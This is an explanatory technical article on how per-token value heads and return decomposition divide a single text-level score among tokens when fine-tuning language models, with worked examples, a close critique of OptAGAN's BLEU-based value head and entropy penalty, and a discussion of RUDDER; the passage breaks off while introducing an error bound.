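# Per-token value heads: dividing one score for a text among its tokens when fine-tuning language models

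## Why a single score for a text leaves the credit of each token open

A language model writes a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When developers fine-tune a model, meaning they train it further, they often have only one score for each text. The score may come from an automatic metric, a check that the final answer is correct, or a reward model, which is a network trained to imitate human preferences. A per-token value head is a small network that takes the vector the language model computes at each token and outputs a number for that token. Training can use these numbers to treat the tokens differently even though the text received only one score.

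Tirotta and Lodi (2021), in *OptAGAN*, used a per-token value head to split a sentence's score among its tokens. Value heads can also predict the final reward from each point in the text, as the critics do in Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Both uses address a problem older than language models. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions, call it the credit assignment problem. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, trace it to the long delay between an action and its effect on reward.

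### A text as a chain of choices

In reinforcement learning, an agent in some state takes an action and moves to a new state. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes text generation in these terms. The state is the prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old prefix with that token appended, so the only randomness is in the choice of token. Generation stops when the model picks a special end token or reaches a length limit, and the reward comes only then. The policy is the language model itself, which gives every possible next token a probability.

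These chains can be very long, and a single reward at the end may have to cover every token. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) puts the answer to a grade-school mathematics problem at about 500 tokens and the answer to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to more than 30,000. Models that use tools to work through a task routinely exceed 100,000 tokens.

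### The policy gradient

Fine-tuning aims to raise the average score $J$ of the texts that the policy writes. That average is a sum over all possible texts, each text's score $R$ multiplied by its probability $p$. A change in the model's parameters alters the probabilities and leaves the scoring rule alone, so only $p$ needs differentiating (the score can come from any metric, even one with no derivative). Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient of $J$ is the average of $R\,\nabla \log p$ over sampled texts. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, goes through this derivation and arrives at a general form:

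$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the model, $s_t$ for the prefix at position $t$, $a_t$ for the token sampled there, and $T$ for the number of tokens. The policy gave that token probability $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$. Moving the parameters along the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ makes the token more likely, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over sampled texts. The remaining factor is the weight $w_t$. The update makes the sampled token more probable after that prefix if the weight is positive and less probable if it is negative, and the size of the weight sets the strength of the update.

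In the plain derivation, $w_t$ equals $R$ at every position. Suppose a metric gives the sentence "A dog sleeps on the sofa" a score of 0.8, and each word is one token. The update then raises the probability of all six tokens with a weight of 0.8. Even if "sleeps" was a poor choice and a good ending made up for it, "sleeps" gets the same weight as the ending. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training reasoning models, samples several texts per prompt and compares their scores, but it also gives every token of a text the same weight. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) illustrates the objection to equal weights with a mathematical proof, where picking the right lemma may matter more than producing the tokens that grammar requires.

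### Token reward, value and advantage

Three different quantities could replace the flat 0.8, and they are easy to confuse because each is a single number per token.

A token reward is a share of the score, and the shares of a text should add up to that score. A value belongs to a prefix: it is the final score to expect if the policy writes the rest from there. An advantage measures how much better the chosen token turned out than the policy's average choice at that point. Schulman and colleagues define it as the expected reward after taking the action minus the expected reward before taking it. For a text with one score at the end, this comes to the value after the token minus the value before it. With invented numbers for the dog on the sofa:

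| Token | Token reward | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| dog | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| sleeps | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| on | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.50 | +0.10 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| sofa | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.80 | +0.30 |

The token rewards add up to the score, 0.80. The advantages add up to 0.30, which is the score minus the 0.50 expected before the first word. The sum of the values isn't meaningful, because each value is already a forecast of the whole score.

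"Sleeps" has a positive token reward, since its share of the score is 0.10, but its advantage is negative because the policy usually scores higher after "A dog" than after "A dog sleeps". Advantages depend on the policy, so they can change even when the sentence and its score don't. If further training made the policy always finish "A dog sleeps on the" with "sofa", the value before that last word would rise to 0.80 and the advantage of "sofa" would fall to zero.

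The policy and the scoring rule together determine the value of a prefix, and with enough computing power anyone can estimate it closely by sampling many completions (rollouts) and averaging their scores. The token rewards in the table have no single correct value, since giving each word a flat 0.133 would also add up to 0.80.

### What a baseline may depend on

Giving every token the same weight is less wrong than it looks. Suppose that after "A dog" the policy has only two options, "sleeps" and "runs", and picks each half the time. Texts that continue with "sleeps" score 0.4 on average and texts that continue with "runs" score 0.8, so the value of the prefix is 0.6, as in the table. The model has an adjustable number for each option, called its logit, and a higher logit makes the option more probable. The gradient of the sampled word's log-probability with respect to the logit of "sleeps"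 is +0.5 if the policy sampled "sleeps" and −0.5 if it sampled "runs".

When the whole score is the weight, an average "sleeps" text moves the logit of "sleeps" up by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and an average "runs" text moves it down by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Each occurs half the time, so the mean movement is −0.1. "Sleeps" becomes rarer, as it should, even though every sampled text that contained it pushed its logit up. The decrease comes entirely from the "runs" texts, so the training run has to sample enough of them.

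Now subtract 0.6 from every score. The average weights become −0.2 and +0.2, and both kinds of text move the logit of "sleeps" down by 0.1. The mean is still −0.1, with much less noise around it. A number subtracted in this way is a baseline. It leaves the average alone because the probabilities of all possible next tokens must sum to one, so that for any number $b$ that is fixed before the policy samples the token,

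$$\sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta \sum_{a} \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

A weight that doesn't depend on which token was sampled pushes each possible token in proportion to how often it occurs, so the pushes cancel on average. Stanford's course notes *Policy Gradients* state that a baseline must not depend on the sampled action but may depend on the prefix. The mean score of other texts sampled from the same prompt meets this condition. So does a learned estimate of the prefix's value, and even a bad estimate only adds noise.

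In *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the condition fails by giving a value model the finished text and its reward while it estimated values for prefixes of that text. The model learned to return the reward. Its training error fell to zero, and its outputs were uncorrelated with those of a value model that met the condition. Subtracting this baseline from the reward gives every token a weight of zero, so the policy learns nothing.

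Subtracting a baseline still leaves a token with credit for what came after it. The dog sentence scored 0.8, and subtracting the 0.6 expected after "A dog" gives "sleeps" a weight of +0.2, which still includes credit for the lucky ending. To get the advantage of −0.20 from this one text, training also needs the value after "sleeps". That value depends on the sampled token, so errors in it don't cancel on average as errors in a baseline do. Schulman and colleagues show that the observed reward minus a baseline gives an unbiased gradient however poor the baseline is, whereas the difference between neighbouring values generally gives one only if the value function is correct. A head that supplies credit therefore has to be much more accurate than one that supplies a baseline.

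### Counting rewards from a token onward

The same cancellation applies to rewards that came before a token. They were already fixed when the policy chose the token, so they add only noise to its update. *Extra Material*, a page of proofs from OpenAI's teaching site Spinning Up, derives this in full and uses an everyday example to explain why later rewards are different. Someone decides each morning, with even odds, whether to jog or go to work early. Knowing what happened the day before doesn't change those odds, but knowing that the person went to work early rules out a jog. Later events carry information about the choice, so the cancellation fails for later rewards, and a token is usually weighted by the sum of rewards from that token onward.

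With a single score at the end, this rule removes nothing, because the whole 0.8 comes after every choice and so counts toward all six words. The weights differ once a head has split the score. In the invented split, "dog" gets 0.75, "sleeps" 0.55 and "sofa" 0.35. The first word, "A", gets the largest weight, the full 0.80, only because the most reward is still to come at that point. These sums still need a baseline to separate good choices from bad ones.

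Dropping the earlier shares is harmless only if the later tokens could not have changed them. A head on a left-to-right language model meets this condition because the vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Cutting the final score into six equal parts violates it, because each part then varies with the ending. Dropping the first five parts would leave "sofa" with a sixth of the weight it should have.

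### Hidden states and the head that reads them

A language model passes the prefix through a stack of layers. At each token position, the last layer produces a vector, the hidden state, from which the output layer computes a logit for every token in the vocabulary. By default, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has 768 numbers per hidden state and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, according to Hugging Face's documentation.

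In its simplest form a value head multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight of its own, adds up the products and adds a constant:

$$v_t = u_1 h_{t,1} + u_2 h_{t,2} + \dots + u_{768} h_{t,768} + c$$

The value head has 769 parameters, compared with about 38.6 million in the output layer that turns the same vector into logits. Some value heads add one or two layers between the vector and their output.

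Freezing a network means leaving its parameters unchanged while another part learns. Training the head on a frozen language model takes little compute, because the model has to compute the hidden states anyway to write the text, and no gradient has to travel back through its layers. However, the head can use only what those 768 numbers already contain, and a linear head can use only what a weighted sum can extract. If the language model later changes, its hidden states change too, and the head's old weights may no longer fit. A critic in PPO is not limited to a frozen model's hidden states, but it takes considerably more compute, since it is usually, as Lambert describes it, an additional copy of the language model that learns alongside the policy.

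The name "value head" refers only to this piece of architecture. Lambert compares two kinds of model that put the same head on every token. An outcome reward model is trained on fixed labels to predict whether the text will end in a correct answer. A value function is trained on texts the current policy has just generated to predict the reward still to come under that policy, so its targets shift as the policy improves. A head with the same 769 weights could also be trained to output token rewards.

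### Four questions for any per-token number

The first question about a value head is what its output means. Zhang warns against using "credit" for both predictive value and causal contribution. A causal claim compares the score a text received with the score it would have received if one token had been different. The result depends on which token replaces the original and on who or what writes the rest of the text.

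The value for each token can be fitted to a sum over the whole text, to the final score repeated at every prefix, or to a set of human preferences. These targets constrain the value of an individual token to very different degrees.

Most of the computation happens outside the value head. For example, estimating the value at every position of a 1,000-token text from eight completions per position would require 8,000 extra completions.

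Manvi and colleagues ran a small check of predicted token values against something other than the model's training target. They took nine evenly spaced points in each of 16 texts, sampled eight completions from every point and compared the average reward with the predicted value. A conventional value model, which sees only the problem and the text so far, had an error of 0.29 in the middle third of a text. The paper describes its measure as squared error, and the rewards were 0 or 1. If that description is right, a constant guess of 0.5 would have done better, since its squared error can never exceed 0.25. Eight completions give only a rough reference, but few checks are as direct. A rise in the policy's score after training is weaker evidence that the token values are right, because a policy can also improve when every token gets the same weight.

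## OptAGAN: a value head that splits a BLEU score among tokens

OptAGAN generates single sentences that resemble those in a dataset, such as image captions or lines from news articles. It gets no prompt, so no particular sentence is the right answer. Tirotta and Lodi judged the output mainly with BLEU, a metric that counts the words and phrases a text shares with real texts. In the last of three training stages, the value head turns one BLEU score per sentence into a reward for every token.

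### The three training stages

The first stage starts from *Optimus* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a network that compresses a sentence into one vector and then reconstructs the sentence from that vector. The language model BERT compresses the sentence, and a 12-layer GPT-2 reconstructs it. GPT-2 normally predicts each token from the preceding tokens alone, so Li's team gave it the sentence vector in two ways. One matrix turns the vector into twelve new vectors, one per layer, and each layer can use its own vector as if it belonged to an earlier token. Another matrix turns the sentence vector into 768 numbers, which the model adds to the input vector of every token. The twelve layer vectors worked much better than the addition, and using both worked slightly better still. Tirotta and Lodi trained this pair of models further on each target dataset, for one pass through the data or, with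 the small caption dataset COCO, for five.

In the second stage they trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator network turns random noise into a sentence vector. A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish these vectors from the ones that BERT produces for real sentences, and the generator is trained to make that harder. Because neither network handles words, the GAN avoids a common problem with text, which is that no gradient can pass back through the sampling of a token. But it also means the discriminator can't assess the wording that GPT-2 finally produces.

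The third stage fills that gap with reinforcement learning on GPT-2. The generator supplies a vector, GPT-2 samples a sentence from it, the metric scores the sentence, and the value head divides the score among the tokens. A policy gradient then updates GPT-2. The prefix here includes both the sentence vector and the tokens written so far. The vector carries information about length, tense and topic, so the hidden state at an early token may already partly indicate how the sentence will continue.

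### A score with an obvious split

BLEU comes from machine translation. Papineni (2002) calculates its single-word version, BLEU-1, by counting the words of a text that also occur in a reference translation and dividing by the number of words in the text. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in any single reference, so "a a a a a a" gets 2/6 if the reference with the most "a"s has two. A further factor lowers the score of texts that are too short. Word order doesn't affect BLEU-1, but BLEU-2, BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 also count matching sequences of up to two, three and four words.

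In translation, BLEU compares a sentence with reference translations of the same source sentence. OptAGAN has no source sentence, so Tirotta and Lodi compare each generated sentence with all the reference texts at once. A word counts as a match if it occurs in any of them. With thousands of references, nearly every ordinary word matches, so BLEU-1 penalises little besides rare words, heavy repetition and short sentences.

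Tirotta and Lodi chose BLEU-1 as the reward because using longer word sequences made almost no difference to the results, and because single words were slightly faster to score and gave intermediate values that were easier to understand. BLEU-1 also has an obvious split among words. Apart from the length factor, each matched word in a sentence of $n$ words adds $1/n$ to the score, and an unmatched word adds nothing. In an 11-word caption with ten matches, the matched words should get 0.09 each and the remaining word zero. Few scores for text allow such a direct check of token rewards. The paper reports neither this check nor any token rewards.

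### The head and its loss

Tirotta and Lodi train the head to minimise the gap between the sum of its outputs and the sentence's score:

$$\left|\sum_{t=0}^{T} \nu(S_t \mid \rho) - R^{ex}\right|$$

Here $\nu$ is the head, $S_t$ the state at position $t$, $\rho$ the hidden states of GPT-2, and $R^{ex}$ the BLEU-1 score. The head's output at position $t$ is the token reward $R_t$.

Tirotta and Lodi train the head alone for 200 epochs with a learning rate (the factor that scales each change to the parameters) of 0.0001. They then fine-tune GPT-2 for 1,000 epochs, with 32 sentences per batch and a learning rate of 0.000001. They chose such a small rate to keep the structure of the original sentences. All three stages together took at most 24 hours on a single Tesla V100, a data-centre GPU.

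In the notes to their released code, Tirotta and Lodi credit the idea of the head to trl, a software library for reinforcement learning on language models. *Welcome to Transformer Reinforcement Learning (trl)*, the introduction to an early version, describes an extra number per token that can serve as a value function. According to *I know what is AutoModelForCausalLM*, a discussion on the forum of the AI company Hugging Face, trl's head projects the last hidden states onto one number. OptAGAN adopted this architecture, but only the sum of its numbers has to match the reward, whereas in trl each number is a forecast of the reward by itself.

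In the paper's notation, the policy is only the last layer of GPT-2, which turns hidden states into logits. If the rest of GPT-2 stays fixed during fine-tuning, the same sentence vector and tokens always give the same hidden states, which are the value head's inputs. However, Hugging Face's version of GPT-2 by default uses the same matrix for the last layer and for the tokens' input vectors. Unless the code separates the two, training the last layer would also change the input vectors, and therefore every hidden state.

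### One update of the head

Take the caption "A dog sleeps on the sofa" again, with its invented score of 0.8, and suppose the head currently gives each of the six tokens 0.10. The outputs add up to 0.60, so the error is 0.20. Raising any one output by 0.01 would reduce the error by 0.01, whichever token it belongs to. Writing $v_t$ for the outputs and $R$ for the score,

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial v_t}\left|\sum_{k} v_k - R\right| = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{k} v_k - R\right) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

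The loss pushes all six outputs upward with equal force. (With a squared error the push would grow with the size of the error, but it would still be the same for every token.)

However, the outputs can't move independently, because one set of weights produces all of them. Suppose for simplicity that a hidden state has two numbers instead of 768, with (1, 0) for a noun and (0, 1) for any other word. A linear head without a constant then has two weights, both currently 0.10. An update changes each weight by the learning rate times the sum of the corresponding numbers in the sentence's hidden states. The caption has two nouns and four other words, so with a learning rate of 0.01, the weight for nouns rises by 0.02 and the weight for other words by 0.04.

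| Tokens | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| dog, sofa | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| A, sleeps, on, the | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Sum over the caption | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The error is now zero. "The" has a higher token reward than "sofa" only because the caption contains more non-nouns than nouns. The score of 0.8 contained no information about how much each word contributed to it.

A different caption can supply some. Suppose "Dog on sofa, cat on chair" scores 0.6. It has four nouns and two other words, and the head's values for them sum to 0.76. This is too high, so the next update lowers the weight for nouns twice as much as the weight for other words. Repeated updates on the two captions, with shrinking steps, lead to the only pair of weights that fits both, about 0.07 for a noun and 0.17 for any other word.

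The head can therefore learn about individual tokens only by comparing sentences, and it can distinguish tokens only where their hidden states differ. In the example, "dog" and "sofa" have the same vector, so they will always get the same reward. Real hidden states differ at every position, so the head can make much finer distinctions, but it also has many more ways to match the sentence scores while dividing them wrongly among the tokens.

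### The penalty for confident choices

Rewarding BLEU alone made the sentences better but less varied. Tirotta and Lodi tried adding diversity metrics to the reward and changing the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, but every gain in quality still came with a loss of diversity. Adding a penalty at positions where the policy is confident about the next token did help.

The penalty uses entropy, $H$, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. It is zero if one token has all the probability, and with natural logarithms it is 0.69 for an even choice between two tokens. For an even choice among all 50,257 tokens of GPT-2 it would be 10.8. The added term is

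$$R^{in}_t = \log\left(\operatorname{clamp}(H, 0.2, 1)\right),$$

where the clamp replaces any entropy below 0.2 with 0.2 and any entropy above 1 with 1.

| Probabilities of the next token | Entropy | Added term |
|---|---|---|
| One certain token | 0 | −1.61 |
| Two tokens, 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| Two tokens, 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.33 | −1.12 |
| Two tokens, 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.37 |
| Three equally likely tokens | 1.10 | 0 |

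These numbers are large compared with the token rewards. In an 11-token caption with a BLEU-1 score of 0.9, the average reward is about 0.08 per token, and the full penalty is twenty times that. The full penalty also exceeds 1, the score of a perfect sentence. As a rule of thumb, Tirotta and Lodi recommend penalties lower than the maximum overall reward, and the printed formula breaks this rule unless the code rescales one of the two terms.

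Tirotta and Lodi intend the penalty to make the output more diverse, because a token chosen with low entropy then needs enough reward to keep its high probability. But the entropy is fixed before the policy samples a token, so every possible next token gets the same penalty. The penalty is therefore a baseline and doesn't affect the average gradient, although they present it as a reward.

In the case with probabilities 0.90 and 0.10, the updates cancel on average. When the policy samples the likely token, the weight of −1.12 lowers that token's logit by 1.12 × 0.10 = 0.112. When it samples the unlikely token, the same weight raises the likely token's logit by 1.12 × 0.90 = 1.008. The decrease happens nine times as often as the increase but is one ninth as large, so the average change is zero.

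In the printed gradient, each token's weight leaves out the penalties at later positions, and the entropy itself is not differentiated. Changing either could make the penalty favour diversity on average. If the weight included later penalties, a token that leads into a stock phrase would score worse than one that leaves several continuations open.

The cancellation assumes that training samples tokens with exactly the policy's probabilities. Tirotta and Lodi generate sentences from the finished system with top-p sampling at 0.9, which keeps only as many of the most probable tokens as it takes to cover 90% of the probability. They don't state how they sample during fine-tuning. If they also use top-p sampling there, the unlikely token in the example would never be sampled, so the penalty would lower the likely token's logit every time and really would make the policy less confident.

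### The printed gradient

Token rewards and penalty come together in the formula that updates GPT-2:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\left(\sum_{k=0}^{t} \gamma^k R_k + R^{in}_t\right) \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(A_t \mid \rho, S_t, \theta)\right]$$

$A_t$ is the token sampled at position $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor. If $\gamma$ is below 1, rewards at later positions count for less. The paper gives no value for $\gamma$, and the examples here set it to 1.

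The sum runs from the start of the sentence up to token $t$. A policy gradient normally counts rewards from token $t$ to the end. De Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, for example, sum from $t$ onward in training their text generator ScratchGAN. With the token rewards invented earlier for the dog caption, the two rules give nearly opposite weights:

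| Token | Token reward | Sum up to the token | Sum from the token onward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| dog | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| sleeps | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| on | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| sofa | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The limits are unlikely to be an isolated misprint, because Tirotta and Lodi printed the same ones in the conference version, and their general formula for the policy gradient also stops at $t$ in both versions. The code may still do something different.

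The hidden state that the head uses determines what the policy can learn from the printed weights. GPT-2 chooses "sleeps" from the hidden state at "dog", then takes "sleeps" as input and computes a new hidden state at that position. The head could compute the token reward for "sleeps" from either hidden state.

Suppose first that the state excludes the chosen token, so the head computes the reward for "sleeps" from the hidden state at "dog". The reward would then be the same if the policy had picked "runs". The earlier rewards and the entropy penalty were also fixed before the policy picked the token. The entire weight is therefore a baseline, and the average gradient is zero at every position. Fine-tuning would add noise to GPT-2 without training it toward a higher BLEU score.

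If the state includes the chosen token, the reward for "sleeps" can differ from the reward for "runs". The earlier rewards and the penalty still cancel on average, so each token's update depends only on its own share of the score. Say the head gives "sleeps" 0.10 and "runs" 0.05, and the policy picks each half the time. The average change to the logit of "sleeps" is then

$$0.5 \times 0.35 \times 0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.0125,$$

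which is the same as without the 0.25 that "A dog" had already earned. "Sleeps" becomes more probable. Yet in the example from the previous section, sentences that continued with "sleeps" scored 0.4 on average and sentences that continued with "runs" scored 0.8. The rule can't take this into account, because the benefit of "runs" arrives with later tokens.

Such short-sighted credit may do little harm with BLEU-1, because whether a word matches a reference hardly depends on the words after it. A policy that picks the best-scoring word at each step will therefore usually write a high-scoring sentence. The same rule would fail badly on a mathematical proof, where an early step can determine whether the conclusion is correct.

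The paper doesn't make clear which hidden state the head uses. Its notation gives the head and the policy the same $S_t$, which can't contain the token the policy is about to choose. But Tirotta and Lodi describe the head as estimating how much each token contributes to the reward, which makes sense only if the hidden state includes that token.

### Before and after fine-tuning

Tirotta and Lodi report scores for the system before and after the reinforcement learning stage on four datasets: news sentences (EMNLP News 2017), short scene descriptions (SNLI), image captions (COCO) and restaurant and shop reviews (YELP). They use BLEU and Backwards-BLEU (BBLEU), which scores real test sentences using the generated sentences as references. BBLEU falls if the system leaves out much of what real sentences contain, so it measures diversity.

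| Dataset | Average length in words | BLEU-4 before | BLEU-4 after | BBLEU-4 before | BBLEU-4 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP News | 28.8 | 0.284 | 0.356 | 0.278 | 0.350 |
| SNLI | 9.7 | 0.524 | 0.525 | 0.361 | 0.362 |
| COCO | 11.3 | 0.617 | 0.620 | 0.396 | 0.399 |
| YELP | 96.4 | 0.456 | 0.458 | 0.449 | 0.451 |

The news sentences improved by about a quarter on both measures, while results on the other three datasets barely changed. Tirotta and Lodi attribute this to the model's starting quality, and report that fine-tuning changed very few words in the SNLI and COCO sentences.

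Gains of 0.001 to 0.003 are too small to count as evidence. The tables give one figure per system, without showing how much it varies between training runs. *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (Semeniuta, Severyn and Gelly, 2018) had already criticised this practice, because text GANs can be extremely sensitive to their random starting point and to small changes in settings. OptAGAN's own figures show how much the settings matter. Tirotta and Lodi trained the GAN with two schedules for alternating between generator and discriminator. On COCO, the schedule they did not choose for fine-tuning reached a BLEU-4 of 0.627 without reinforcement learning, higher than the finished system's 0.620. On SNLI, changing the schedule raised BLEU-4 by 0.040, while fine-tuning raised it by 0.001.

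In a separate experiment with more room for improvement, Tirotta and Lodi added a GAN to the original Optimus, without training Optimus further on COCO, and fine-tuned GPT-2 with a higher learning rate than before.

| Fine-tuning | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 | BBLEU-2 | BBLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.641 | 0.198 | 0.752 | 0.266 |
| 1,000 epochs | 0.707 | 0.243 | 0.752 | 0.286 |
| 5,000 epochs | 0.829 | 0.402 | 0.717 | 0.283 |

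BLEU-4 doubled but remained far below the 0.617 that the system reached on COCO without reinforcement learning, when Optimus was first trained for five passes over the 10,000 training captions.

If the weights ignored the sampled token and the policy sampled from its full distribution, the updates would be noise with an average of zero. Such noise would hardly produce so large and steady a rise, so at least one of these conditions probably did not hold. The weights may have depended on the sampled token, either because the head used hidden states that include it or because the code sums the rewards from $t$ onward. Truncated sampling could also explain the rise, even if token credit contributed nothing. If training never samples unlikely tokens, any positive weight shifts probability from them to the likely ones. The policy then writes safer sentences, which tends to raise BLEU and lower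 diversity.

Diversity did fall in the long run, with BBLEU-2 dropping from 0.752 to 0.717. Tirotta and Lodi attribute this to a bias in how the model finds high-reward tokens. Fine-tuning scores only the tokens that the policy samples, so good alternatives may never get a score, and the quality of the original model limits what the method can achieve. They suggest a larger entropy penalty. Their explanation is plausible, but the reward would favour repetition even if the policy tried every token. BLEU scores each sentence separately, so a policy that always wrote the same perfect caption would get the highest possible reward. A larger penalty wouldn't change this if its average effect is zero, as it is in the printed gradient.

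None of these experiments isolates the value head. The simplest test would repeat the fine-tuning with the whole BLEU-1 score as the weight of every token. Another would shuffle the head's outputs among the tokens of each sentence, which keeps their sum but assigns them to tokens at random. A third would leave out the entropy term. Tirotta and Lodi report none of these tests. They write that the head gave better results than a text discriminator, but they give no figures for that comparison. The gain on the news sentences therefore reflects the third stage as a whole, and the share due to dividing the score among tokens is unknown.

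### BLEU as reward and yardstick

The reward and most of the evaluation use the same family of metrics. Training on BLEU-1 and testing on BLEU-4 offers some protection, since only BLEU-4 accounts for word order. But a policy that moves toward common words will also produce more common phrases, so both scores can rise without the sentences making more sense.

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues used a 5-gram model, which picks each word based only on the four words before it, to show how misleading BLEU can be. They trained it on EMNLP News, the dataset on which OptAGAN made its one large gain. The model's samples were very poor, but they scored 20.67 out of 100 on BLEU-5, against 20.73 for real training data. Semeniuta and colleagues also found that BLEU is not sensitive to a loss of meaning in generated text. BLEU-1 is an even weaker reward because it ignores word order.

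Tirotta and Lodi acknowledge that BLEU detects only small problems of syntax and correlates poorly with human judgement. They also report the Fréchet distance, which compares the distribution of generated sentences, represented as vectors, with that of real ones. Lower is better. On the news sentences this distance fell from 0.784 to 0.674 after fine-tuning, so the improvement there isn't confined to BLEU. However, they also show that the Fréchet distance depends heavily on sentence length and can favour a system merely because its sentences have the right lengths.

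Token rewards are also only as informative as the score they divide. After training on SNLI, OptAGAN generated the sentence "the man is sweating because they are blue". All eight words are ordinary and would probably match some reference, so the correct split of BLEU-1 would give each word one eighth of the score. "They" and "blue", which make the sentence absurd, would get the same reward as "man" and "sweating". Even a value head that recovered this split perfectly would give GPT-2 no signal to avoid either word.

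## Return decomposition: what fitting a sum can and cannot recover

OptAGAN's value head is a small example of return decomposition. In reinforcement learning, the return is the total reward of one episode, or one complete run of a task. For a language model that gets one score per text, the return is that score. Return decomposition trains a network to predict the return from the steps of an episode, then uses the network to assign each step a share of that return.

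*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduced return decomposition for tasks in which a reward arrives long after the action that earned it. Its network predicts the return after every step. Later versions and OptAGAN's loss impose only the much weaker requirement that the step rewards add up to the return.

### Credit from a changing forecast

RUDDER uses an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. After each step the LSTM predicts the final return, and the reward for the step is the change in that prediction. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, trained a small version with the loss

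$$\left(g_T - R\right)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(g_t - R\right)^2,$$

where $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, $R$ the return and $\lambda$ a weight of 0.5. The best prediction from an unfinished episode, by squared error, is the average return of the episodes that begin in the same way. For a text, that is the value of the prefix.

The caption "A dog sleeps on the sofa" from the first section scored 0.80. If the LSTM predicts every value correctly, RUDDER starts from a prediction of zero, so "A" gets 0.50. Every other word gets the change in value, which is its advantage in the first section's table, and the rewards add up to 0.80.

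Arjona-Medina and colleagues call a redistribution optimal if the expected future reward is zero whatever has happened so far. They prove that this holds exactly when the expected reward of each step is the difference between two consecutive expected returns. For a given policy, only one of the splits with the right sum meets this criterion. Meeting it also makes learning easier, because each step's reward then contains all the credit for that step, without noise from later events.

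PPO with RUDDER learned faster than PPO alone on 32 of 52 Atari games and slower on the other 20. Its final scores were higher on 29 games and lower on 23. The large gains came on four games with long delays, such as Bowling, where the score for a throw arrives well after the throw.

Any error in the prediction also becomes a reward. If the prediction falls from 0.60 to 0.55 at a word that doesn't affect the score, that word gets a reward of −0.05. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn about such spurious rewards. They chose an LSTM partly because its consecutive predictions share a memory, so their errors tend to cancel when one prediction is subtracted from the next.

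### Regression on the total

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, analysed a simpler approach. They assume that every combination of state and action has a reward of its own, and that the learner sees only the sum over an episode. The learner then looks for step rewards $\hat r$ whose sums match the observed returns. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, write the loss as

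$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(R - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \hat r(s_t, a_t)\right)^2\right].$$

The average runs over recorded episodes. No term in the loss refers to an individual step.

The method assumes that the return is at least approximately such a sum. Ren and colleagues give as examples the distance a robot has run and the number of products a factory makes. BLEU-1 is close to such a sum if all sentences have the same length, because each matched word then adds the same amount.

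Other scores can't be written as a sum of fixed rewards for each word. Suppose a metric for positive reviews gives "very good" and "not bad" a score of 1, and "very bad" and "not good" a score of 0. If each word had a fixed reward, the four rewards would have to add up to 2 to match the first pair of texts and to 0 to match the second. The best fit by squared error predicts 0.5 for all four texts, so it doesn't distinguish the positive ones from the negative ones.

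### Two scores for three unknowns

Even if the score is a sum, the totals may not determine its parts. Suppose the text "a b" scores 1 and the text "a c" scores 0. The rewards then satisfy

$$r_a + r_b = 1, \qquad r_a + r_c = 0.$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $r_b - r_c = 1$, but $r_a$ can take any value. The rewards 0, 1 and 0 for a, b and c fit both scores, and so do 5, −4 and −5. If a third text, "b c", scores 0.5, then $r_b + r_c = 0.5$, and the only solution is 0.25 for a, 0.75 for b and −0.25 for c.

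Real data leave many such gaps, so Efroni and colleagues add a small penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared rewards, to ensure that the regression always has exactly one solution. With only "a b" and "a c" and a very small penalty, the solution is about 0.33 for "a", 0.67 for "b" and −0.33 for "c". The penalty favors small rewards, so these values depend on it as well as on the two scores.

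Efroni and colleagues also bound the error of the estimate. Let $x$ be the vector of errors in the estimated rewards and $d_i$ the vector that counts how often each step occurs in episode $i$. With high probability,

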